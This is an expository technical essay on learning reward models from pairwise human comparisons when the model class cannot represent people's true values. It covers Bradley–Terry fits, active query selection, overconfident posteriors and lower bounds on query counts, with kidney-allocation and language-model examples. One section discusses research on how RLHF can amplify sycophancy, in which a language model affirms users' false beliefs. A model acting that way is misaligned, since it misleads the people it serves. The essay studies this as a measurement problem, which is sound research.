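# Learning Human Values from Few Questions When the Reward Model Cannot Represent Them

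## Learning what people value from a limited number of questions

Preference learning estimates what people want from the choices they make. A researcher repeatedly shows someone two options and records which one they pick, then fits a reward model, a function that scores every option, with higher scores for those the person likes better. Developers of large language models rely on reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to a prompt, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys RLHF from a statistician's point of view. Other fields also use preference learning. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate which patients the public would put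 first for a donated kidney.

Collecting answers from people is expensive and tries their patience. Active learning reduces the number of answers needed by choosing each question based on earlier answers. This reduction depends on an assumption about the form of people's values, and that assumption may be false.

### From a choice to a score

Freedman and colleagues invented eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. They asked each of 289 people about all 28 possible pairs, and each of these questions is called a pairwise query.

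To get from choices to scores, a researcher has to assume something about how a score produces a choice. Nearly everyone assumes the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, a person picks A over B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that a person will choose either one with probability 0.5. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. In the kidney survey, the young, light-drinking, healthy patient had a reward 1.44 higher than the same patient with skin cancer, so the model predicts that 81 people in 100 would choose the healthy one. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward would not change them, and comparisons can never determine a reward's absolute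 level.

The researcher must also choose a model class, which is the set of reward functions to consider. The standard choice is linear, meaning that each option is described by d numbers, called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning then means finding the d weights. Liu and colleagues point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. The features may be few and readable, like a patient's age, or they may be the internal activations of a neural network, 4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA 7B.

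*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from another kidney survey. The example below uses the patients from that question, with weights invented for illustration.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| Life years gained | 25 | 25 | 0.1 | 0 |
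| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

Patient A leads by 0.9, so someone with these weights picks A about 71 percent of the time. Both patients would gain 25 years of life, so the answer carries no information about the weight on life years. To estimate that weight, the learner has to ask about two patients who would gain different numbers of years.

### Choosing the next question

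The learner, the program that fits the reward model, presents a pair, records the person's answer, refits the model to all the answers so far, and selects another pair. It repeats this loop for a set number of answers, then returns the latest fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as alternating this loop with training the system that the reward model is supposed to guide. A passive learner draws its pairs at random, while an active learner selects them by a rule that uses the current fit, so its choices also depend on the model class.

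The refitting step can produce a single best set of weights, or it can keep a probability for every possible set, as in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024). After each answer, this second method multiplies each set's probability by the probability of that answer under those weights.

The simplest selection rule picks the pair whose predicted probability is nearest one half, which makes its outcome the most uncertain under the current fit. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same intuition, that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative. For a linear reward, the information that one answer adds about the weights is p(1 − p) times a matrix that grows with the feature differences between the two options, where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 −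 p) is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.21 for patients A and B, and 0.01 when the outcome is 99 percent certain. But closeness alone is a poor guide, because two almost identical patients also give a probability near one half, and their feature differences are so small that the answer adds almost no information.

A prediction of 50 percent is ambiguous in another way. It can come from ignorance of the weights or from good evidence that the person is indifferent, in which case asking again is a waste. Expected information gain separates the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the predicted answer, measured in bits, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the weights were known. Suppose two sets of weights are equally probable, and for some pair, one predicts A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing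 the weights would leave 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both sets predict 0.5, the gain is zero.

Ellis and colleagues treat this as the leading method but criticize it for giving every weight the same importance, including weights that hardly affect any decision. They prefer questions that bring the remaining plausible reward functions into agreement about behavior. With either method, the learner computes a question's value using only the reward functions in its model class. A reward function outside the class starts with probability zero, and no answer can raise that probability.

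Bandit algorithms, by contrast, have to choose well while they learn. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees feedback only on what it picked. The usual approach, called optimism, is to add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and act as if the total were true. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) adapts this approach to comparisons, with linear scores and Bradley–Terry answers. For every pair on offer, its algorithm adds a margin to the estimated difference in score, which is wide where past comparisons carry little information. It keeps the items that beat all rivals once the margin is added, and among those it compares the two whose difference is most uncertain.

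The measure of success here is regret, the total value lost across all rounds by not choosing the best option. Saha and Gopalan define the regret of each round as the best available score minus the average score of the two items compared. If A is the best patient available and the learner compares A with B, whose score is 0.9 lower, the regret for that round is half of 0.9, or 0.45. A round has zero regret only when the learner compares the best option with itself.

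### Why few answers can be enough

Suppose a person could state the exact reward of any patient. With four features, the rewards of four suitably varied patients would determine the four weights, and the learner could then calculate the reward of every other patient. Each answer about one option gives the learner information about every option that shares its features. This relies on realizability, the assumption that the true reward function is in the model class.

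Comparisons carry less information than exact rewards, but geometric structure can still reduce the number of questions a learner needs. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) considers n objects in a d-dimensional space, with a ranking that agrees with distances in that space and answers that contain no errors. A learner that chooses its comparisons adaptively can recover a typical ranking from a number of them proportional to d log n. For 1,000 objects in five dimensions, that is about 50, ignoring constant factors. Without the geometric structure, sorting 1,000 objects takes at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible orders. Even with the structure, a learner that picks pairs at random needs almost all 499,500 possible comparisons.

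The same contrast holds for regret. With N unrelated options, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(NT). With rewards linear in d features, the optimistic algorithm of Saha and Gopalan keeps regret to about d√T, which does not depend on the number of options. A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper improves on this by a factor of about √d. For example, with a million options, ten features and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for unrelated options is 100,000. That exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing if regret is at most 1 per round. The d√T bound for linear rewards is 1,000, an average regret of 0.1 per round.

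The proof in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) makes it easy to see where realizability is used. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a user's search query, picks two of K actions, and observes which one wins. Each model in the class predicts how strongly each action beats every other action in a given context, so the class can include circular preferences, which no reward function produces. The algorithm takes these predictions from a regression method and randomizes its choice so that the loss in any round stays below a multiple of the squared prediction error plus a fixed term for exploration. Summing these bounds over T rounds gives regret of order √(KT log M) for a class with M models, and about √(dKT) for a linear class of dimension d.

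The regression method, however, is only guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best member of the class. Under realizability, that member is the truth, and the total squared error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Otherwise, even the best member keeps making errors, their sum can grow in proportion to T, and the regret guarantee no longer holds. Saha and Krishnamurthy state that regret growing more slowly than T is then unattainable on their measure, which compares the learner with the strongest reply to its choices in each round. Matching the best policy on a fixed list is a weaker goal that remains possible, but the known algorithms that achieve it at the √T rate are too slow to run on most lists of interest.

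In practice, far fewer comparisons can be enough. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. They project a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed when their method uses a million. Some of the gain comes from updating the models continually as answers arrive rather than from asking better questions. The answers also came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, whose scores were turned into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner's assumption about how answers arise was therefore correct by construction, which cannot be guaranteed with people.

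### Measuring how wrong the class is

Misspecification is the failure of realizability: no member of the model class equals the true reward function. Its size has a standard definition, which Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use for linear rewards. Write r* for the true reward function. For each member r of the class, find the option on which r is furthest from r*. The misspecification level ε is the smallest value that this largest error can take:

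ε = min over r in the class of ( max over options x of |r*(x) − r(x)| ).

Realizability is the case ε = 0. ε depends on the worst option rather than the average one, so a class that is nearly perfect for ordinary patients can still have a large ε because of one unusual patient.

Suppose a person cares whether a patient has elderly dependents but not how many. Having any is worth 0.6, and everything else enters as a weighted sum. The true contribution for zero, one, two and three dependents is then 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A linear model has to add the same amount for each dependent. With a constant term, its best fit is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is off by 0.2 in three of the four cases, so ε is 0.2. An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose one patient has three dependents, and another has one dependent but has waited three years longer. If each year of waiting is worth 0.1, the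 person favors the patient who has waited longer by 0.3, but the linear model scores the patient with three dependents 0.1 higher.

The survey by Freedman and colleagues allows a rough estimate from real answers. They fitted a separate score to each of their eight patients. If we treat the logarithms of those scores as the truth, the closest weighted sum of the three features is off by at most about 0.11, on a scale where the best and worst patients are 5.9 apart. Most of the error comes from an interaction between age and drinking. Among patients without cancer, heavy drinking lowers the log score of a 30-year-old by 2.27 and that of a 70-year-old by 1.82. The weighted sum therefore fits well here, and sampling error may account for part of the small gap. But the scores pool the answers of 289 people, so a weighted sum could fit them well even if it fits individual people poorly.

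When ε is above zero, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound for linear bandits of order √(dT), up to logarithms, plus a term of order ε√d·T log T that grows with every round. Their lower bounds show that reducing the error to near ε can require an enormous number of queries.

### Noise, a wrong class and a wrong feedback model

Suppose the learner has learned the weights in the table and predicts that the person will pick A, but the person picks B. This can happen for several reasons, which require different remedies.

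The surprising answer may be noise. The Bradley–Terry model predicts B in 29 cases out of 100, so an answer of B need not mean that anything is wrong. More answers average out the noise. If noise is the only cause, the share for A across a hundred independent answers to such a question will usually be within about five points of 71 percent.

A person's reward may lie outside the class of rewards the learner can represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Ten of them applied thresholds to features or transformed them in some other non-linear way, like the person who asks only whether there are dependents. If the learner's reward model is linear in those features, more questions will make it more confident in its weights but will not correct the mismatch.

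The feedback model, the assumed rule that leads from rewards to answers, can also be wrong even when the reward is exactly the weighted sum in the table. Someone who finds the choice hard may pick whichever patient appears at the top of the screen. Freedman and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the order for half of their participants. People also change their minds partway, as 4 of the 20 did in the interviews about kidney allocation, but the usual feedback model assumes one fixed reward behind all the answers. Adding features to the reward does not fix these problems, because the mistake is in the step from reward to answer.

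A single answer is not enough to distinguish these cases, and a learner that assumes realizability and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model will treat every unexpected answer as noise. Keswani and colleagues (2024) list stable preferences, a suitable model class and limited noise as separate assumptions behind active learning, and simulate what happens when each one fails.

The weighted sum lets an answer about A and B inform decisions about thousands of patients nobody was asked about. If the sum is wrong, the same answer leads to errors in those decisions, and an active learner also uses the wrong sum to choose what to ask next. The question is how much this reduces accuracy, and whether more questions, or different ones, can restore it.

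## What a reward model settles on when no member of its class is right

If a learner keeps drawing questions from the same query distribution, the noise in the answers averages out and its fitted reward converges. It converges to the true reward function if the model class contains that function and the questions are varied enough. Otherwise it converges to the best-in-class reward, the member of the class that fits the truth best. Which member that is depends on the questions, because a reward can fit well on some pairs and badly on others.

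### What fitting minimizes

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the reward that makes the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimizing a penalty of −log q for each answer, where q is the probability the reward gave to that answer. Suppose people choose A over B with probability p, and the reward predicts q. The average penalty is then

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = h(p) + KL(p‖q).

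The term h(p) is the penalty for predicting p exactly, and no reward can avoid it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If 80 percent of people choose A, a prediction of 80 percent costs 0.500 per answer on average (with natural logarithms), and a prediction of 64 percent costs 0.561. The difference of 0.061 is the divergence.

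In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a survey of many pairs minimizes the average of these divergences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The same holds for maximum likelihood in general. Lecture notes from Stanford University derive the general result in a few lines, and Halbert White set out precise conditions for it in 1982.

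Under realizability, the weights do not affect which reward the fit converges to. The true reward has zero divergence on every pair, so no other reward can beat it under any weighting. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the short proof. A learner can then ask mostly about close calls, or mostly about young patients, and still learn the true reward, because its choice of questions affects only how fast it learns.

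This holds only if the questions distinguish well enough between the rewards in the class. To measure this, Pukdee and colleagues take two rewards and divide how much they disagree on the pairs in the survey by how much they disagree on the options where people will use the result. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two rewards in the class. It is zero if every question is like the one about patients A and B, which carried no information about the weight on life years. When connectivity is above zero and the class contains the true reward, that reward can be found with enough answers.

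When the class does not contain the truth, reducing the divergence on one pair can increase it on another, and the weights on the pairs determine the compromise. For the person in the earlier example, having any elderly dependents is worth 0.6, however many there are. A linear model fitted to this person's answers by the same method can converge to different weights per dependent, depending on which patients are compared. If the learner compares only patients who have no dependents with patients who have one, the weight converges to 0.6, and a patient with three dependents gets 1.8. If it compares only patients who have at least one, the weight converges to zero. An equal mix of all possible comparisons gives about 0.18.

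### Three options and four surveys

A simple example shows how much the result can change. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three options in the order A, B, C, 20 percent rank them C, A, B, and 20 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers according to their own ranking, without mistakes. A beats B with 80 percent of the vote, B beats C with 80 percent, and A beats C with 60 percent.

No Bradley–Terry reward reproduces all three numbers. In that model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their rewards. Since these differences add, the odds multiply. Odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and for B over C therefore imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94 percent, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1. In the model, a large majority implies a large gap in value, but here the majorities depend on which people dissent on each pair. One minority ranks B above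 A, a different minority ranks C above B, and both rank C above A.

The table gives the best fit, with unlimited answers, under four query distributions.

| Pairs in the survey | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 80% | 80% | 60% | none |
| AB and BC only | 80% | 80% | 94% | A, B, C |
| AB and AC only | 80% | 27% | 60% | A, C, B |
| AC and BC only | 27% | 80% | 60% | B, A, C |
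| All three equally | 64% | 64% | 76% | A, B, C |

When the survey covers only two of the three pairs, the model can match both percentages exactly, because three rewards have only two independent differences. Those differences then determine its prediction for the third pair. In the survey of AB and AC, A's reward is higher than B's by log 4, or 1.39, and higher than C's by log 1.5, or 0.41. C's reward is therefore 0.98 higher than B's, and the model predicts that 73 percent of people prefer C to B. In fact, 80 percent prefer B. In the survey of AC and BC, the same arithmetic puts B's reward 0.98 above A's, so the model ranks A second even though most people prefer A to B and A to C.

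When all three pairs are equally common, no rewards can match every win rate exactly. The rewards that minimize the loss make each option's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. A wins 0.8 of its contests with B and 0.6 with C, for a total of 1.4, and the totals for B and C are 1.0 and 0.6. Rewards of 0.58, 0 and −0.58 meet these conditions. They put the options in the right order, but every predicted win rate is off by about 16 percentage points.

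The surveys with two pairs are more troubling because the error shows only on the pair that each survey left out. Each fit has zero divergence on its own questions, so a researcher who tested the model on held-out answers from the same survey would find that it predicts them as well as any model could.

The problem can remain even when the learner asks about every pair. Suppose it asks about AB and AC equally often and about BC less often. The fitted rewards of B and C are equal when BC makes up one question in seven, and below that share C ranks above B. Likewise, if AC and BC are equally common and AB makes up less than one question in seven, B ranks above A. A passive learner takes its query distribution as given, while an active learner creates one through the questions it chooses. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) analyze this as a separate source of error in *Representative, Informative,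 and De-Amplifying*.

These preferences contain no majority cycle. A beats both rivals and B beats C, so a majority vote yields the order A, B, C. Bradley–Terry still cannot represent them, because it requires A's margin over C to be larger than both A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and here it is smaller than both. People often attribute Bradley–Terry's failures to cycles, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, but much milder patterns like this one also rule the model out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, accordingly lists cycles and differences between annotators as separate violations.

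The mistake is the assumption that a single assignment of rewards to A, B and C, passed through the Bradley–Terry formula, describes the whole population's answers. A larger model class would not help, because this one already includes every possible assignment.

### The same effect with a true reward

The query distribution can also reverse a ranking when there is a single true reward but the model class is too small to contain it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs such a case for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each setting of the language model's parameters implies a reward for every response, and DPO fits this implied reward to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model class is therefore the set of rewards the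 network can imply.

In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The language model has one adjustable parameter, and near its starting point it can only imply rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, fitting their reward gap gives an α close to 1, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. If almost all comparisons are between the first and second responses, the fitted α is near −0.5, which ranks the best response first but puts the other two in the wrong order.

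The imbalance need not be extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, the fit ranks the first response above the second once comparisons between the first and third exceed about 65 percent of the total. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data, perfect optimization and a starting model that gives all three responses equal probability, so scarce data and missing coverage cannot explain the reversal.

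Pukdee and colleagues used a simulation to check that more data brings the fitted reward closer to the best-in-class reward without making its predictions correct. They generated answers from a known reward, then altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry reward could reproduce them, while keeping the best-in-class reward the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted reward's typical distance from the best-in-class reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the probabilities were unaltered. The first few thousand answers improve the fit in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from that improvement which case applies.

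They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using the same features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and tested all of them on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82 percent of the test comparisons correctly. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, reached 74 and 75 percent. Both had lower connectivity to the test questions. This is weaker evidence about misspecification than the simulation, because the datasets also differ in who gave the answers, and 10,000 comparisons leave some noise. It does show that the choice of comparisons matters in practice when the model class stays the same.

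### When the fit reverses a preference statistic

Developers often care more about a reward model's general tendencies, such as sycophancy, than about any single pair of responses. A sycophantic language model affirms a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study whether people's comparisons predict sycophancy. They pair a response that agrees with a user's false claim with one that corrects it, and compute the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response. Their statistic is the average of these log-odds over all such pairs, weighted by how often the language model produces each response.

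If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this statistic equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. The sign of that difference determines whether a small amount of training on the reward makes the language model more or less sycophantic. A developer could then read the direction of the effect directly from the survey.

Shapira and colleagues show that this reading can fail when the model is wrong. In their counterexample, the language model produces two agreeing responses, a and b, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and two correcting responses, c and d, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. People choose b over d 98 percent of the time, but they favor the correction in the other three mixed pairs, choosing c over a 59 percent of the time, d over a 87 percent, and c over b 64 percent. The 98 percent preference has log-odds of 3.9, which raises the average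 log-odds to +0.316, so by this measure people favor agreement. But in the best Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data, agreeing responses score 0.066 lower on average than correcting ones.

The reversal happens because the fit cannot reproduce the 98 percent vote for b over d. That would require placing d far below b, but people also choose d over c 94 percent of the time and c over b 64 percent of the time, which pulls d up. The fit gives b a reward only 0.3 higher than d's, which predicts a 58 percent vote for b. Because the fit understates this preference, the other pairs outweigh it. Exchanging the labels of the two groups reverses the example, so that the statistic favors correction and the fitted reward favors agreement.

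Unlike the population with three options, this example contains a majority cycle, since b beats d, d beats c and c beats b. The numbers are also hand-picked and the gap is small, so the example proves that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. Shapira and colleagues give a condition that rules out a reversal. If all the actual and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, the fitted gap is positive whenever the statistic exceeds the average prediction error divided by δ(1 − δ). With probabilities between 20 and 80 percent and an average error of 2 points, a statistic above 0.125 guarantees a positive gap. In the counterexample, the average error is about 17 points and one probability is 98 percent, so the statistic would have to exceed almost 9 for the guarantee to apply.

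### Why the posterior narrows around a wrong answer

A Bayesian learner can still become overconfident even though it keeps a probability for every reward in the class, because those probabilities measure only how well each reward fits compared with the others. Each answer multiplies the odds between two rewards by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that answer. The odds in favor of the better-fitting reward therefore grow exponentially with the number of answers, at a rate equal to the difference between the two rewards' average divergences.

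When the survey asks about AB, BC and AC equally often, the reward in the table that predicts 64, 64 and 76 percent has an average divergence of 0.061, and the one that predicts 80, 80 and 94 percent has 0.166. The difference is 0.104 per answer, so if both rewards started out equally probable, the odds in favor of the first are typically around 30,000 to 1 after 100 answers. These odds correctly favor the better of two wrong rewards, but the learner's output presents them as near certainty about what people prefer.

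With 3,000 answers, 1,000 for each pair, and a prior that does not strongly favor any reward, the learner's 95 percent interval for the share preferring A to B runs from about 61.5 to 66.5 percent, but the actual share is 80 percent. For A over C, the interval is about 74 to 78 percent, but the actual share is 60 percent. A hundred times as many answers would make both intervals ten times narrower but would not move their centers closer to the actual shares. In this small example, anyone could count the votes and see that they conflict with the predictions. A survey of thousands of different patients or responses may include each pair only once, so there would be no vote count to compare with the prediction.

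Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior (the learner's distribution over the class after the answers) eventually concentrates on a limited set of members even when none is true. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when a single member has the lowest divergence, the posterior approaches a bell curve around that member under fairly general conditions, with a width that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. Concentration does not require a fixed number of parameters, as *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved versions of the bell-curve result that need no technical smoothness assumptions when the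 log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, as it is for linear rewards under Bradley–Terry.

The interval can be unreliable even for the best-in-class reward. Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a learner who estimates an average, assuming the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate converges to the right value, but the interval's width depends on the assumed standard deviation, not the real one. If the real standard deviation is 3, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the average only about 49 percent of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as necessary. Statisticians can correct the width by estimating the standard deviation from the data, but the corrected interval still surrounds the best-in-class value.

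Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle when several members fit equally well. Suppose people are evenly divided between A and B, and the class contains only two rewards, one with A ahead by 1.1 and one with B ahead by 1.1. The first predicts that 75 percent of answers will favor A and the second predicts 25 percent, so they are equally wrong. If both start equally probable, the odds in favor of the first are 3 raised to the power of A's lead in votes. After 10,000 answers, a lead of 100 votes for either option is ordinary, and it puts the odds at 3^100 to 1 in favor of the matching reward. Further answers will eventually reverse the lead, and the posterior will come to favor the other reward just as strongly.

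## Lower bounds on the number of questions needed to find a good option

The fits in the previous section used unlimited answers. When the learner can ask only a few questions and the model class is slightly wrong, it can no longer rule out an option based on its features. The number of extra questions it therefore needs depends on how good an option it has to find.

The learner must name an option whose reward is less than δ below the best. Lattimore and colleagues analyze this task under conditions that favor the learner. The learner queries one option at a time and sees its exact reward. It knows every option's features and the misspecification level ε, and it can choose each query based on all earlier answers. If the task takes many queries under these conditions, it takes at least as many when answers are noisy or ε is unknown.

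### One good option among k

Suppose one of k options has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. With δ = 1, the learner has to name the good option. If it has no features to use, it can only check options one at a time.

Suppose one of k options is good, chosen uniformly at random. Every answer is 0 until the learner finds it. Each 0 rules out the option queried but doesn't help the learner choose among the rest, so the learner might as well fix the order of its queries in advance. The good option is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so finding it takes about k/2 queries on average, or about 500,000 for a million options.

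Letting the learner fail occasionally only slightly reduces the number of queries it needs. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner that must find the good option among k with probability 0.9, whichever option is the good one, needs at least 0.9k queries in the worst case. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error over a sequence of decisions. Each possible sequence is an option, so k grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give more than a million sequences.

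If the reward were exactly a weighted sum of d features, d suitably varied queries would determine the weights and therefore the best option, however large the number of options k is. With an error of ε in the weighted sum, the number of queries needed to find a good option can again grow with k.

### Features that fit every possibility

Suppose first that the options' feature vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the weights are the good option's feature vector, each option's score is its inner product with that vector. This is 1 for the good option and 0 for every other, so the weighted sum is exactly right. But a d-dimensional space can contain at most d such vectors, and with k = d options, solving for the weights takes as many queries as checking every option.

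A space can hold far more vectors that are almost at right angles to one another than vectors that are exactly so. If d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², there are k vectors of length 1 in d dimensions whose inner products with one another all lie between −ε and ε. For a million options and ε = 0.2, about 2,760 dimensions are enough, fewer than the 4,096 activations of LLaMA 7B.

Du and colleagues prove this by drawing the k vectors at random. The inner product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d in size, and the probability that its square exceeds β/d is at most e^(−β/4) for any β of 6 or more. With β = 8 log k, the limit β/d is at most ε², and the probability that a given pair exceeds it is at most 1/k². There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds the limit is below one half, and suitable vectors must therefore exist.

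We use these vectors as the features of the k options, and again use the good option's vector as the weights. The good option scores 1, which is its true reward. Every other option has a true reward of 0 and scores between −ε and ε. The weighted sum is therefore within ε of the true reward on every option.

The same holds whichever option is good, because that option's own feature vector can serve as the weights. The features were drawn before anyone knew which option would be good, so they give no clue to which one it is. A learner that knows all the features, and knows that some weighted sum of them is correct to within ε, still has to examine about k/2 options.

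### The price of accuracy

An error of 0.2 is large when the best reward is 1. To cover smaller errors, Lattimore and colleagues shrink the prize. They give the good option a reward of δ and multiply the weights by δ, so the inner products only have to stay within ε/δ. The result is that for every δ above ε, there are options and d-dimensional features for which the learner needs at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

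queries to come within δ of the best. The table gives this bound for 1,001 features.

| Accepted shortfall δ | Queries needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 19,000,000,000,000 |
| 3ε | 540,000 |
| 4ε | 1,200 |
| 5ε | 74 |

At one query per second, the queries in the first row would take almost 600,000 years. The bound falls quickly as the multiple of ε increases, and at 5ε it is no longer useful, since even a correct weighted sum would take 1,001 queries to learn. With more features, the bound stays large at higher multiples of ε. With 4,097 features, it is about 390 million queries at 5ε.

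The formula gives almost no bound when there are few features, but a simpler argument partly makes up for this. Suppose the features include a constant, and one option, the exception, has a reward of 2ε while all the others have a reward of 0. Predicting ε for every option is then off by exactly ε each time. Any option can therefore be the exception, whatever the other features are, and finding it takes about k/2 queries even if the constant is the only feature. The nearly perpendicular vectors allow larger exceptions. With a million options, the exception can be worth about 3ε if there are 1,001 features and about 6ε if there are 4,097. In general, its size grows with √d.

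The possible loss is modest when ε is small. If ε is 0.01, a learner with 1,001 features that misses an exception among a million options loses about 0.03. The lower bound implies that eliminating the last few multiples of ε in loss can take more queries than anyone could ask, but it leaves open whether the learner can find a decent option with few queries.

### What a few thousand well-chosen queries guarantee

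For any set of features, a learner can reach accuracy of order ε√d with a manageable number of questions. It does this using optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements in advance.

The choice matters for the person who values having any elderly dependents at 0.6, however many there are. Suppose the learner may ask for the exact contribution of two of the four possible numbers of dependents and must then draw a straight line through the answers. If it asks about zero and one, the line again predicts 1.8 for three dependents, which is 1.2 too high, or six times the ε of 0.2. If it asks about zero and three, the line predicts 0.2 for one dependent and 0.4 for two, so the worst error is 0.4, or twice ε. The class and the person are the same in both cases, but asking about widely spaced numbers keeps the error from growing as the line is extended.

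In general, let ρ(a) be the share of queries that go to the option with feature vector a, and let G be the sum of ρ(a)·aaᵀ over all options. The leverage of an option with features b is bᵀG⁻¹b, which measures how strongly errors in the answers can change the prediction for b. In the example, the two features are a constant and the number of dependents. The option with three dependents has leverage 26 when the queries go to zero and one dependents, and 2 when they go to zero and three.

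The average leverage of the queried options always equals d, so the highest leverage among all options is at least d. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some query distribution has a highest leverage of exactly d. That distribution may have to cover up to d(d + 1)/2 options, which is 501,501 for 1,001 features. Lattimore and colleagues allow a leverage of up to 2d, which needs only about 4d log log d + 16 options.

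The learner queries each of these options once and fits the weights by least squares, with each answer weighted by ρ. The true reward of each option is a weighted sum plus a deviation Δ(a) of at most ε. Least squares would recover the weighted sum exactly if the deviations were zero, so they alone cause the error. For an option b, the error in the predicted weighted sum is

Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) bᵀG⁻¹a.

This error is at most ε times the ρ-weighted average of |bᵀG⁻¹a|. That average is at most the square root of the ρ-weighted average of (bᵀG⁻¹a)², which equals the leverage of b. Since the leverage is at most 2d, the error is at most ε√(2d). The option's own deviation can add another ε, so every estimated reward is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward. In the example with dependents, where the leverage is 26, the same reasoning limits the error in the estimated reward to 1.22, and the actual error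 was 1.2.

The learner then chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate may be too high by the full error, ε(1 + √(2d)), and the estimate for the best option may be too low by the same amount, so the chosen option can be worse than the best one by as much as 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

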